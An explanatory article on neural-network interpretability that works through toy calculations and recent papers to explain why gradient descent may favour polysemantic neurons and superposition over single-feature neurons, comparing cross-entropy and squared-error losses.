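# Why gradient descent may favour distributed codes over single interpretable neurons

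## What does it mean for a neuron to stand for one thing?

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic function made of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells. Each neuron turns many input numbers into one output number. People who want to understand a trained network often begin by asking what its neurons respond to. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a dog's ear, a person could label the neurons and use the labels to follow the computation. Researchers found many neurons in real networks that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. There are several arguments that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours such neurons over ones that respond to a single thing.

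### What a neuron computes and how it gets its weights

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) estimate that MLP layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

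A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It has a list of input weights $w_i$, one for each entry of the residual stream $h$. The neuron multiplies the entries by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant $b_i$. It then passes the sum through a nonlinearity $\sigma$. The simplest nonlinearity, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation:

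$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $v_i$. The layer scales every output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the lot to the residual stream:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

(Real models also rescale $h$ before the layer uses it, and add a constant at the end.) The input determines how much of $v_i$ the layer adds, but cannot change the direction of $v_i$. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

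Many current models use gated neurons. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the two together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons of this type. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, and a negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector. Some researchers therefore count the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron separately.

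Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and runs the network on a batch of examples. A formula called the loss then condenses the errors in the outputs into one number. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with $\eta$ as the step size, and repeats this a great many times:

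$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Small experimental networks often train on mean squared error instead, the average squared difference between a prediction and its target. An error of 1 contributes 1 to that average and an error of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so small errors add very little to the loss.

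Both losses depend only on the outputs, and neither contains a term for how easily a person could label a neuron, so whatever a neuron comes to stand for is a by-product of lowering the loss. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky observed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that, for hidden units, nothing specifies "what their values should be, even during training".

### Features, and two ways to code four animals

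The things a neuron might stand for are called features, though the field has no agreed definition of the term. Gurnee and colleagues take a feature to be a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this is Python code". Here, the term means any such property that the network represents. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated.

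A neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things because the observer doesn't know the concept that connects them. A reader's comment under the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a unit that tracks entropy. The unit responds both to warmth and to two gases mixing, so the researcher labels it polysemantic. The answer can also depend on whether we look at a neuron's inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about the Gospel writer John. The neuron responds to two topics, but in both cases what it adds to the residual stream promotes the word "John".

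Suppose a layer has to represent which of four animals is in a picture, and each neuron is either on (1) or off (0).

| Animal | Four neurons | Two neurons (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| horse | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| cow | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

The four-neuron scheme is a neuron-aligned code, in which each feature has its own neuron. In the two-neuron scheme, neuron A fires for cats and dogs, and neuron B fires for cats and horses. This is a distributed code, which represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

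The distributed code halves the number of neurons but has three drawbacks. First, a picture of a cow activates neither neuron, just like a picture with no animal. Second, a dog and a horse together activate both neurons, which is the pattern for a cat. This kind of error, in which features that share neurons get mistaken for one another, is called interference. Third, a single neuron in the next layer can't detect some groups of animals. Suppose a later neuron should fire for cats and cows but not for dogs and horses. It only needs positive weights from the cat and cow neurons in the four-neuron code, but no weights work in the two-neuron code. With weights $p$ and $q$ from A and B and a constant $c$, firing for cats requires $p + q + c > 0$ and firing for cows requires $c > 0$, so $p + q + 2c$ must be positive. Not firing for dogs and horses requires $p + c \le 0$ and $q + c \le 0$, so the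 same sum must be zero or less.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the general point with an example of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a code with one neuron for each pairing needs 16 neurons, and a later neuron can pick out any set of pairings with a weighted sum. A dense code needs only four neurons, since four binary digits make 16 patterns, but a later neuron then can't pick out most sets of pairings without another nonlinearity.

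A code between these two has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all. People often call this code distributed because a red square turns on two neurons, but each neuron stands for exactly one thing. Olah calls this composition and distinguishes it from representing many features with few neurons. If the features are colours and shapes, the eight-neuron code is neuron-aligned. Its weakness is that a red square beside a blue circle gives the same pattern as a blue square beside a red circle, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call the binding problem in *Distributed Representations*.

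### Polysemanticity, distribution and superposition

Hinton and colleagues defined a distributed representation as one in which each entity is represented by a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Later work needs separate terms for these two properties because one can occur without the other. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and a feature is distributed if its representation spreads over several neurons.

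A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions (for an MLP layer, more features than neurons) by giving them overlapping directions. A direction here is a pattern of activation across the neurons, present more strongly for some inputs than for others. A layer of $d$ neurons can have at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with some of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, and it remains the standard explanation.

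Superposition in a layer's neurons guarantees polysemantic neurons, since there are too few neurons to go round. The reverse does not follow, a point that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes from a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. A layer with two neurons and two features is enough to see why. Let $x$ be the strength of "this text is French" and $y$ the strength of "this text mentions a number". A neuron-aligned layer would carry $x$ on neuron A and $y$ on neuron B. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

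$$a = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Neuron A fires for French and for numbers. Neuron B goes up for French and down for numbers. Anyone who inspected them one at a time would call both polysemantic. But the two features still lie at right angles, and the layer has lost nothing, because a later layer can recover each of them exactly:

$$x = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

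Gated neurons can output the negative values this code needs. A ReLU would set those values to zero unless a constant were first added to make them positive.

A network might have a use for such mixtures. The same essay describes a layer that must multiply two inputs. Since $xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$, the layer could naturally use some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. An observer who varied one input at a time would find that each neuron responds to both. The essay's author has not demonstrated this in a real model, and expects superposition to account for a substantial share of the observed mixing. The cat-like and dice-like mixtures in real networks look much less orderly than a sum and a difference.

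The difference has practical consequences. Some rotation of the axes will turn a rotated code back into clean units. No rotation can do that for a layer in superposition, because there are more features than axes. Here are five possible layers of two neurons each:

| What the two neurons do | Polysemantic neurons? | Distributed features? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires for cats, B for dogs | no | no | no |
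| A and B both fire for cats and for nothing else | no | yes | no |
| A fires for cats and for cars, B never fires | yes | no | no |
| A carries $x + y$, B carries $x - y$ | yes | yes | no |
| A and B share four animals | yes | yes | yes |

Rotating a network's code preserves its information, so information content alone doesn't explain why features would align with individual neurons. The usual explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions.

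### Three things called sparsity

Arguments about mixed neurons lean heavily on the word "sparse", and the literature uses it for at least three different quantities.

Features are sparse in the data when each one is present in only a small share of inputs. For example, most sentences are not in French and do not mention the Titanic. Hinton and colleagues already found that sharing units depends on this sparsity. They analysed "coarse coding", in which each unit responds to a broad range of items and the overlap between active units identifies the item. It works only when few items are present at once. If features are so common that units dedicated to them would be active half the time, coarse coding can only perform worse than those units.

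Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a network's neurons is active on any one input. Many neurons are slightly active nearly all the time, so measuring it requires a rule for which ones count as active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) keeps only the most strongly activated neurons on each token, switches off the rest, and finds the smallest share that holds the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

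Weight sparsity means that most connections between units are exactly zero. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained under this constraint, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.

None of these determines the others. Suppose every picture shows exactly one of the four animals, each equally often. Feature sparsity is then the same for both codes in the animal table, since each animal appears in a quarter of the pictures. But a quarter of the neurons are active at a time in the neuron-aligned code, and half on average in the distributed code. Wiring doesn't determine how often a neuron fires either, since a neuron with a single incoming connection may fire on every token and one connected to everything may fire on one token in a million.

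Gurnee and colleagues use "sparsity" in another sense. They report that "representation sparsity" rises on average with model size, meaning that a simple classifier needs fewer neurons to detect a given feature in larger models. In the terms used above, this is a finding about distribution.

### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists had long argued over the "grandmother cell", an imagined brain cell that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else, when Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described the two extreme positions, one neuron per concept and full distribution. In the same year, Hinton and colleagues granted that one unit per entity was the most straightforward scheme and the easiest to understand, but argued that patterns over shared units often make better use of the hardware. Smolensky developed the same view, treating concepts as patterns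 over many finer "subsymbols", and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still credits him with the point that concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues examined trained image-recognition networks and found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, though Cammarata now interprets this example differently.

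Researchers disagree about how mixed real neurons are. Cammarata (2026) estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while inneratom-ai replies that larger models need more neurons per token.

### Three meanings of "hard to learn"

The claim that single-concept neurons are hard to learn can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

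The claim that gradient descent favours distributed codes can mean that, for a network of a given size, the weights with the lowest loss give neurons that each stand for several things. Even a flawless training method would then produce such neurons, and forcing the same network to have neurons that each stand for one thing would make its predictions worse.

It can also mean that training misses a good solution with clean neurons. Some setting of the weights gives clean neurons and a loss at least as low as the one training finds, but gradient descent, starting from random values, reaches a different setting. One can check this in a small network by setting the clean weights by hand and comparing the loss with that of the trained network. If the claim is right, a better starting point or optimiser could produce clean neurons, but neither would help if mixed neurons predict better.

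The claim that gradient descent favours distributed codes can also mean that clean neurons are possible but require a larger network or more computation. For example, four neurons can represent four animals with one neuron each, but two neurons can't. This is compatible with the claim that mixed neurons are best at a fixed size, since a wider layer may have room for clean neurons at the same loss. How much more is required then matters, because a developer might accept a network twice as large to get readable neurons, but probably not one a thousand times as large.

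## Why would a network trained to predict give one neuron several features?

A layer with fewer neurons than features can either represent a few features with one neuron each and ignore the rest, or use each neuron for several features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that the second option usually predicts better, and illustrated this with an example small enough to check by hand. Their team at the AI company Anthropic had tried to build a language model with readable neurons by letting very few neurons fire at a time. They expected such a model to predict worse, but thought it would still be valuable for research. They gave up because the neurons stayed polysemantic even when the layer had no superposition.

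### Four features and one neuron

The example has four features, A, B, C and D. Each input contains exactly one of them, all four are equally common, and each predicts a different next token with certainty. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off, so it can give only two sets of next-token probabilities, one for each state.

Without the neuron, the network's best prediction is a probability of 1/4 for each of the four tokens, which gives a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

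Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When it is on, the network predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. When it is off, three features remain possible, so the network gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/3 and the loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The neuron is off for three quarters of the inputs, so the average loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

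Now suppose the neuron fires for both A and B. Two tokens are possible when it is on, and the other two when it is off. The network gives the right token a probability of 1/2 every time:

$$L = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss. A neuron for A alone removes all uncertainty about the token when it fires, but it rarely fires, and the rest of the time three tokens remain possible.

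The neuron is polysemantic here because the network does not preserve the distinction between A and B. The layer has a single direction, which represents "A or B", so no later layer can recover which of the two was present. This is not superposition, because a layer in superposition keeps its features distinguishable most of the time.

### A thousand features

*Towards Monosemanticity* stops at four features. The formula and the larger examples that follow extend its argument and do not come from the paper.

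Take $N$ equally common features and a neuron that fires for $k$ of them. The network has to guess among $k$ tokens when the neuron is on and among $N-k$ when it is off, so the loss is

$$L = \frac{k}{N} \ln k + \frac{N-k}{N} \ln (N-k) = \ln N - h\!\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

Here $h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$ is the binary entropy, which measures how unpredictable an on/off event with probability $p$ is. It is zero for an event that always or never happens and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$, at $p = 1/2$. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Since $\ln N$ is the loss without any neuron, $h(k/N)$ is the amount that the neuron saves. For 1,000 features the savings are:

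| Features the neuron fires for | Loss saved (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.325 |
| 500 | 0.693 |

A neuron for half the features saves nearly ninety times as much as a neuron for one of them.

Bricken and colleagues point out that the one-neuron example applies to any layer in which only one neuron fires at a time. Suppose there are still 1,000 features, but the layer has 100 neurons and exactly one fires on each input. If 99 neurons take one feature each, the last neuron has to fire for the other 901. The loss is then zero on 9.9 percent of inputs and $\ln 901 \approx 6.80$ on the rest, which averages 6.13. If every neuron takes ten features instead, the loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of one in ten, and a loss of 6.13 to about one in 460.

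A distributed code has an advantage when two of the 100 neurons fire on each input, because there are $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ possible pairs, enough to give each of the 1,000 features its own. The rest of the network can read these pairs easily. If each token scores 10 points for each of its two neurons that is on, the right token scores 20. If the pairs are spread evenly over the neurons, 38 other tokens share one neuron with it and score 10, and the rest score 0. A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, which here gives a loss of about 0.002.

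Each neuron now fires for 20 features instead of ten, so the neurons are even harder to label one at a time. But the network loses almost nothing, because the pair of neurons that fires identifies the feature. This layer is in superposition because it represents 1,000 patterns with 100 neurons. If neurons could fire in any combination, ten would be enough, since ten on/off neurons can form 1,024 patterns.

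These counts assume that exactly one feature is present at a time. When several are present, they can interfere with each other. In the theory of superposition, whether features share neurons depends on how this interference compares with the benefit of sharing.

### When a feature gets its own neuron

The argument depends on a shortage of neurons. For 1,000 equally common features, and a layer in which exactly one neuron fires, the loss changes with the width of the layer as follows:

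| Neurons | One feature each, last neuron takes the rest | Features spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.13 | 2.30 |
| 500 | 3.11 | 0.69 |
| 900 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With 900 neurons, the even arrangement has 800 neurons with one feature each and 100 with two. With 1,000 neurons the two arrangements are the same, and any sharing would raise the loss. If several neurons may fire at once, a wide layer can reach zero loss with clean neurons or with many different mixed codes, so the loss favours neither. The argument therefore supports expecting mixed neurons only in a layer too small to give every feature its own neuron.

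Whether a neuron should represent one feature or several also depends on how common the features are. When their frequencies are unequal, an on/off neuron saves $h(P)$, where $P$ is the share of inputs on which it fires, so the best neuron is the one that fires closest to half the time. Suppose there are three features with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A neuron for one of the rarer features saves only 0.56. A neuron for the common feature alone fires on half the inputs and saves 0.69, the most that any on/off neuron can save, so adding another feature to it would not save more.

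However, a neuron that fires for the two rarer features and stays off for the common one does exactly as well, because its on/off state carries the same information. This ambiguity disappears in a layer where exactly one neuron always fires, because every group of features then needs its own neuron. In such a layer of $m$ neurons, the lowest-loss solution always gives a separate neuron to any feature present in more than $1/m$ of inputs. If that feature shared a neuron, moving the other features to the least active neuron would make the firing rates more even, and the layer reduces the loss most when its neurons fire equally often. With 100 neurons, a feature must therefore appear in more than 1 percent of inputs to be guaranteed its own neuron. "This text is in English" is easily common enough, while "this text mentions the Titanic" would have to share a neuron.

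*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar rule for a different toy model, in which the network divides a limited capacity among its features. Features share neurons only when a little more capacity for any one of them would lower the loss by the same amount. If a feature is important enough, extra capacity for it keeps lowering the loss more than extra capacity for the others would, so it gets a full neuron.

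### The transformers with one active neuron

*Towards Monosemanticity* credits Brian Chen with training models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation", showing that these neurons were still polysemantic, and then constructing the four-feature example to explain why. The team even tried "1-hot" activations, where only one neuron is active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a layer with one active neuron can't form overlapping patterns.

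If superposition were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, each of these neurons should have responded to a single feature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something else can mix features, but its strength is hard to judge because Bricken and colleagues describe it in only a few sentences. They don't give the number of neurons in these models, the loss, the method for keeping the other neurons off, or the test for polysemanticity, and they don't show any of the neurons.

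The most important missing detail is the width of the models with one active neuron. The main model in the same paper has one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and the team extracted thousands of interpretable features from it. If the models with one active neuron were about as wide, they had far more features than neurons, and the example predicts mixed neurons in that case. A much wider layer might have behaved differently. The mixing could also have come from the training process, because gradient descent could have settled on mixed weights even if clean ones would have predicted just as well. The four-feature calculation doesn't address that possibility because it compares finished networks.

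Real neurons also differ from the one in the example because their activations are numbers, and a network can make use of the size. Suppose one neuron takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the features A, B, C and D, and number the four tokens $j = 0, 1, 2, 3$ in the same order. If $a$ is the activation and $s$ is a constant, let token $j$ have the score

$$s\,(2ja - j^2) = s\,\bigl(a^2 - (a-j)^2\bigr)$$

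A neuron can easily produce the left-hand side, which is the activation times a fixed weight for each token, plus a constant for each token. The right-hand side is largest when $j$ equals $a$, so the correct token always scores at least $s$ higher than any other, and the loss falls towards zero as $s$ grows. A single neuron then separates all four features, while a neuron for A alone leaves a loss of 0.82. The on/off assumption evidently understates what a mixed neuron can do, although noise would blur the levels in a real network.

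A code of this kind is non-linear, because B is a level of activation and has no direction of its own. Something like it may occur in practice. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a January 2024 update in which Anthropic found that forcing a one-layer transformer's activations to be sparse can lead it to use non-linear representations.

Later accounts sometimes misstate why Bricken and colleagues gave up on training for interpretable neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites their paper for the claim that a purely monosemantic model is infeasible because of "unmanageable loss". But they had expected a high loss and were prepared to accept it in a research model. They stopped because sparse activations did not produce readable neurons, however much loss they accepted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives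 a different reason, that many attempts to train for interpretable activations performed poorly and also let superposition "sneak through". Superposition can't explain why neurons still respond to several features when only one neuron fires at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats designing networks to be interpretable as a live research direction, three years after Bricken and colleagues concluded that their version of it was "fundamentally non-viable".

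### Does the loss function make the difference?

The example and the experiments led Bricken and colleagues to believe that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features with mixed neurons rather than fewer features with clean ones, though models trained on mean squared error need not. Because language models are trained on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues did not believe that any change of architecture could produce a fully monosemantic language model.

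The distinction mattered for their own later method, the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse sum of many learned features. The autoencoder is itself a layer of neurons under pressure to fire rarely. If such pressure never produced neurons that each represent one feature, the method would fail for the same reason as the sparse language models. But the autoencoder trains on squared error, so it need not fail for that reason.

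The paper cites earlier toy models for its claim about squared error but does not derive it. Rerunning the four-feature example with squared error shows where the difference comes from. The target is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors over the list. The best prediction for a group of equally likely features is the average of their targets.

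If the neuron fires only for A, the error is zero when it is on. When it is off, the network predicts 1/3 for each of three tokens, and the error is $(2/3)^2 + 2\,(1/3)^2 = 2/3$. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, so the average error is 1/2. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always predicts 1/2 for each of two tokens, and the error is $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$, the same as the average for the neuron that fires only for A.

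The tie holds for any number of equally common features. Guessing among $k$ of them costs $1 - 1/k$ in squared error, and averaging over all the groups gives

$$L = \frac{N - \text{number of groups}}{N}$$

The squared error depends on the number of groups, not their sizes. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, one of which fires at a time, the error is 0.9 whether each neuron takes ten features or 99 neurons take one feature each and the last takes 901.

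The cross-entropy of the same guess is $\ln k$, which grows without limit. Moving from a group of two features to a group of 901 raises the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 6.80, but the squared error only from 0.5 to 0.999. Under squared error, a guess among a few features is nearly as bad as a guess among hundreds. Spreading a large catch-all group across the clean neurons therefore lowers the network's cross-entropy a great deal but does not lower its squared error.

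When two arrangements tie, small changes to the problem determine which is better. If A is slightly more common than B, C and D, the neuron for A alone has the lowest squared error. For that neuron to have the lowest cross-entropy, A has to be more than twice as common as each of the others. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' remark that squared error may favour clean neurons when some features matter more than others.

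Adding a penalty to the loss each time a neuron fires has a similar effect. A neuron for A alone fires on a quarter of the inputs, and a neuron for both A and B fires on half. With squared error, even a small penalty favours the neuron for A, but with cross-entropy the penalty must exceed about 0.52 nats per firing. Sparse autoencoders, including those of Bricken and colleagues, are usually trained with a penalty on activation, so the example gives some reason to expect their units to mix fewer features. Requiring exactly one neuron to fire has no such effect, because total firing is then the same in every arrangement.

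The experimental support for a difference between the losses is weaker than the arithmetic. Bricken and colleagues cite *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), in which Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained small networks on squared error to recover 512 features from 64 mixtures of them. Networks trained with different step sizes reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each.

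But these networks had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, so the four-feature argument gives no reason to expect mixing under cross-entropy either. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. On another task, computing the absolute values of features, Jermyn and colleagues found that cleaner networks had a lower loss, so the tie wasn't a general property of squared error. Bricken and colleagues report that later investigations on more realistic tasks suggested the tie was specific to the original task.

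Training with squared error doesn't guarantee that each neuron will represent only one feature. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks this way and found a dedicated neuron for every feature only when the features were common. When each feature was present in roughly 20 to 50 percent of inputs, the three most important features each had a dedicated neuron, and the next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code. At 12 percent, only one neuron still represented a single feature.

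In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found heavy mixing of natural-language features under squared error. They started from a small language model in which at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could fire on a given token. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of these layers, using squared error and no next-token prediction. The new layer imitated the old one closely, but each of its neurons combined the roles of many original ones. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity the researchers could attribute to a typical new neuron.

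The original model was trained on cross-entropy, and its neurons were readable. This is evidence against the broad claim that cross-entropy prevents readable neurons in a language model, although the setup differs from Chen's in that eight neurons fire at a time and the texts are simple children's stories. Mixed neurons appear under squared error and readable ones under cross-entropy, so the choice of loss alone can't determine whether neurons are readable. The shortage of neurons looks like the more important cause of mixing, and cross-entropy penalises that shortage more heavily.

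### Which features end up together

The features in the example have nothing in common. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, every way of dividing them into groups of ten gives the same loss of 2.30, whether a neuron covers ten dog breeds or one dog breed and nine unrelated things. The argument therefore gives a reason for a neuron to cover several features, but not for the selection to be arbitrary.

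Real features often predict similar tokens, and then the loss does depend on which features share a neuron. Suppose that tokens $x$ and $y$ follow A with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and follow B with probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. Suppose also that C and D predict two other tokens in the same way. A network that could tell all four features apart would still have a loss of 0.67 nats, because the next token is uncertain. A neuron that fires for both A and B raises the loss only to 0.69 nats, because they predict the same two tokens with similar probabilities, while a neuron that fires for both A and C, which predict different tokens, raises it to 1.37.

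Cross-entropy thus favours neurons whose features have similar consequences for prediction. Such a neuron might not look polysemantic. If A is "this text is about a saloon car" and B is "this text is about a van", an observer would call it a car neuron. The neuron's input weights may also favour similar features, because a single weighted sum can pick up features that point in similar directions more easily than an arbitrary set.

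Bricken and colleagues saw signs of this in their one-layer model, though in learned feature directions rather than single neurons. Features formed clusters, and those with similar effects on the output had similar directions. For example, the model had separate features for digits and for letters in base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. Both predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that a digit rarely followed a digit. The team suspected that these similar effects explained the clusters better than the features' tendency to occur together did.

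Co-occurrence also affects which features share a neuron, at least when a layer has to compress. Korznikov and colleagues compared how the neurons of their sparse layer were spread over the neurons of a narrower one, on a scale from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for no overlap. Pairs of sparse neurons that often fired together had an average distance of 0.29, against 0.44 for pairs that tended not to. But the groups were still very mixed. One neuron in the narrow layer included a sparse neuron that fires on "own" and promotes parts of the body, one that fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time, one for verbs after "they", and one for words that follow "together". The narrow layer was trained only to copy another layer's outputs, so any pressure to group features by the tokens they predict was indirect.

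In a mixture-of-experts language model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the "experts". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in these experts are markedly less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers. Each expert receives a restricted and often related set of tokens, so its neurons have fewer unrelated features to represent. The finding is an association between sparse routing and less polysemantic neurons, and models with and without routers also differ in other ways.

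Recent work finds that neurons in ordinary models mix unrelated concepts less than the word "polysemantic" suggests. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller model has one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model has several. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases.

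## When does sharing neurons gain more than it costs?

In the four-feature example, exactly one feature is present at a time, so sharing a neuron causes no interference. In real text, sharing neurons lets a layer represent more features, but many features are present together, so it also causes interference. Whether the extra features outweigh the interference depends mostly on how often the features that share neurons occur together.

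### Squeezing many features through a narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues built the standard model of this trade-off. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. A feature is present with probability $p$, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer of only $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

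Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that same direction, adds a constant $b_i$ and turns negative results into zero. The loss is the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \mathbb{E} \sum_i I_i \, (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Suppose only feature $i$ is present. For every other feature $j$, the output is $\text{ReLU}(x_i \, W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)$, which should be zero. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes small positive interference. Without the final ReLU, interference of either sign causes an error, and the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

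The remaining interference arises mostly when several features are present at once. Two given features are both present in only a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, so this interference shrinks much faster than $p$ as features become rarer.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important ones a direction each and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it began to store the less important ones in overlapping directions, and eventually the most important ones too.

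### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The calculation below compares two of the solutions that Elhage and colleagues considered, but it is not from their paper.

The network can store the first feature and give up on the second. It sets $W = [1, 0]$ and uses the constant $b_2$ to guess the second feature's mean, $p/2$. The first feature comes back exactly. The error on the second is its variance, which is the mean of its square, $p/3$, minus the square of its mean, $p^2/4$:

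$$L_{\text{one}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Alternatively, the network can store both features with opposite signs, $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If at most one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, say with values 0.8 and 0.3, then $h$ is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Two such errors add up to 1/3, and both features are present in $p^2$ of inputs:

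$$L_{\text{both}} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Sharing has the lower loss when $p$ is below 4/7. The loss without sharing is $1/p - 3/4$ times the loss with sharing, so the relative advantage of sharing grows as features become rarer.

| Share of inputs with each feature | Loss, one feature stored | Loss, both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

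At 1 percent, sharing has a loss about 99 times smaller.

Unequal importance makes sharing harder to justify, though not by much when features are rare. If an error on the second feature counts only $I$ times as much as one on the first, with $I$ at most 1, sharing costs $p^2(1+I)/6$ and dropping the second feature costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing then wins when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

A feature a tenth as important as its partner is worth storing once each is present in fewer than 16 percent of inputs.

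As $p$ falls, the best weights jump from $[1, 0]$ to $[1, -1]$ at the point where the two losses cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of each feature from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. The trained networks switched between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension between both features, and dedicating it to the second feature about as sharply as the formulas predict.

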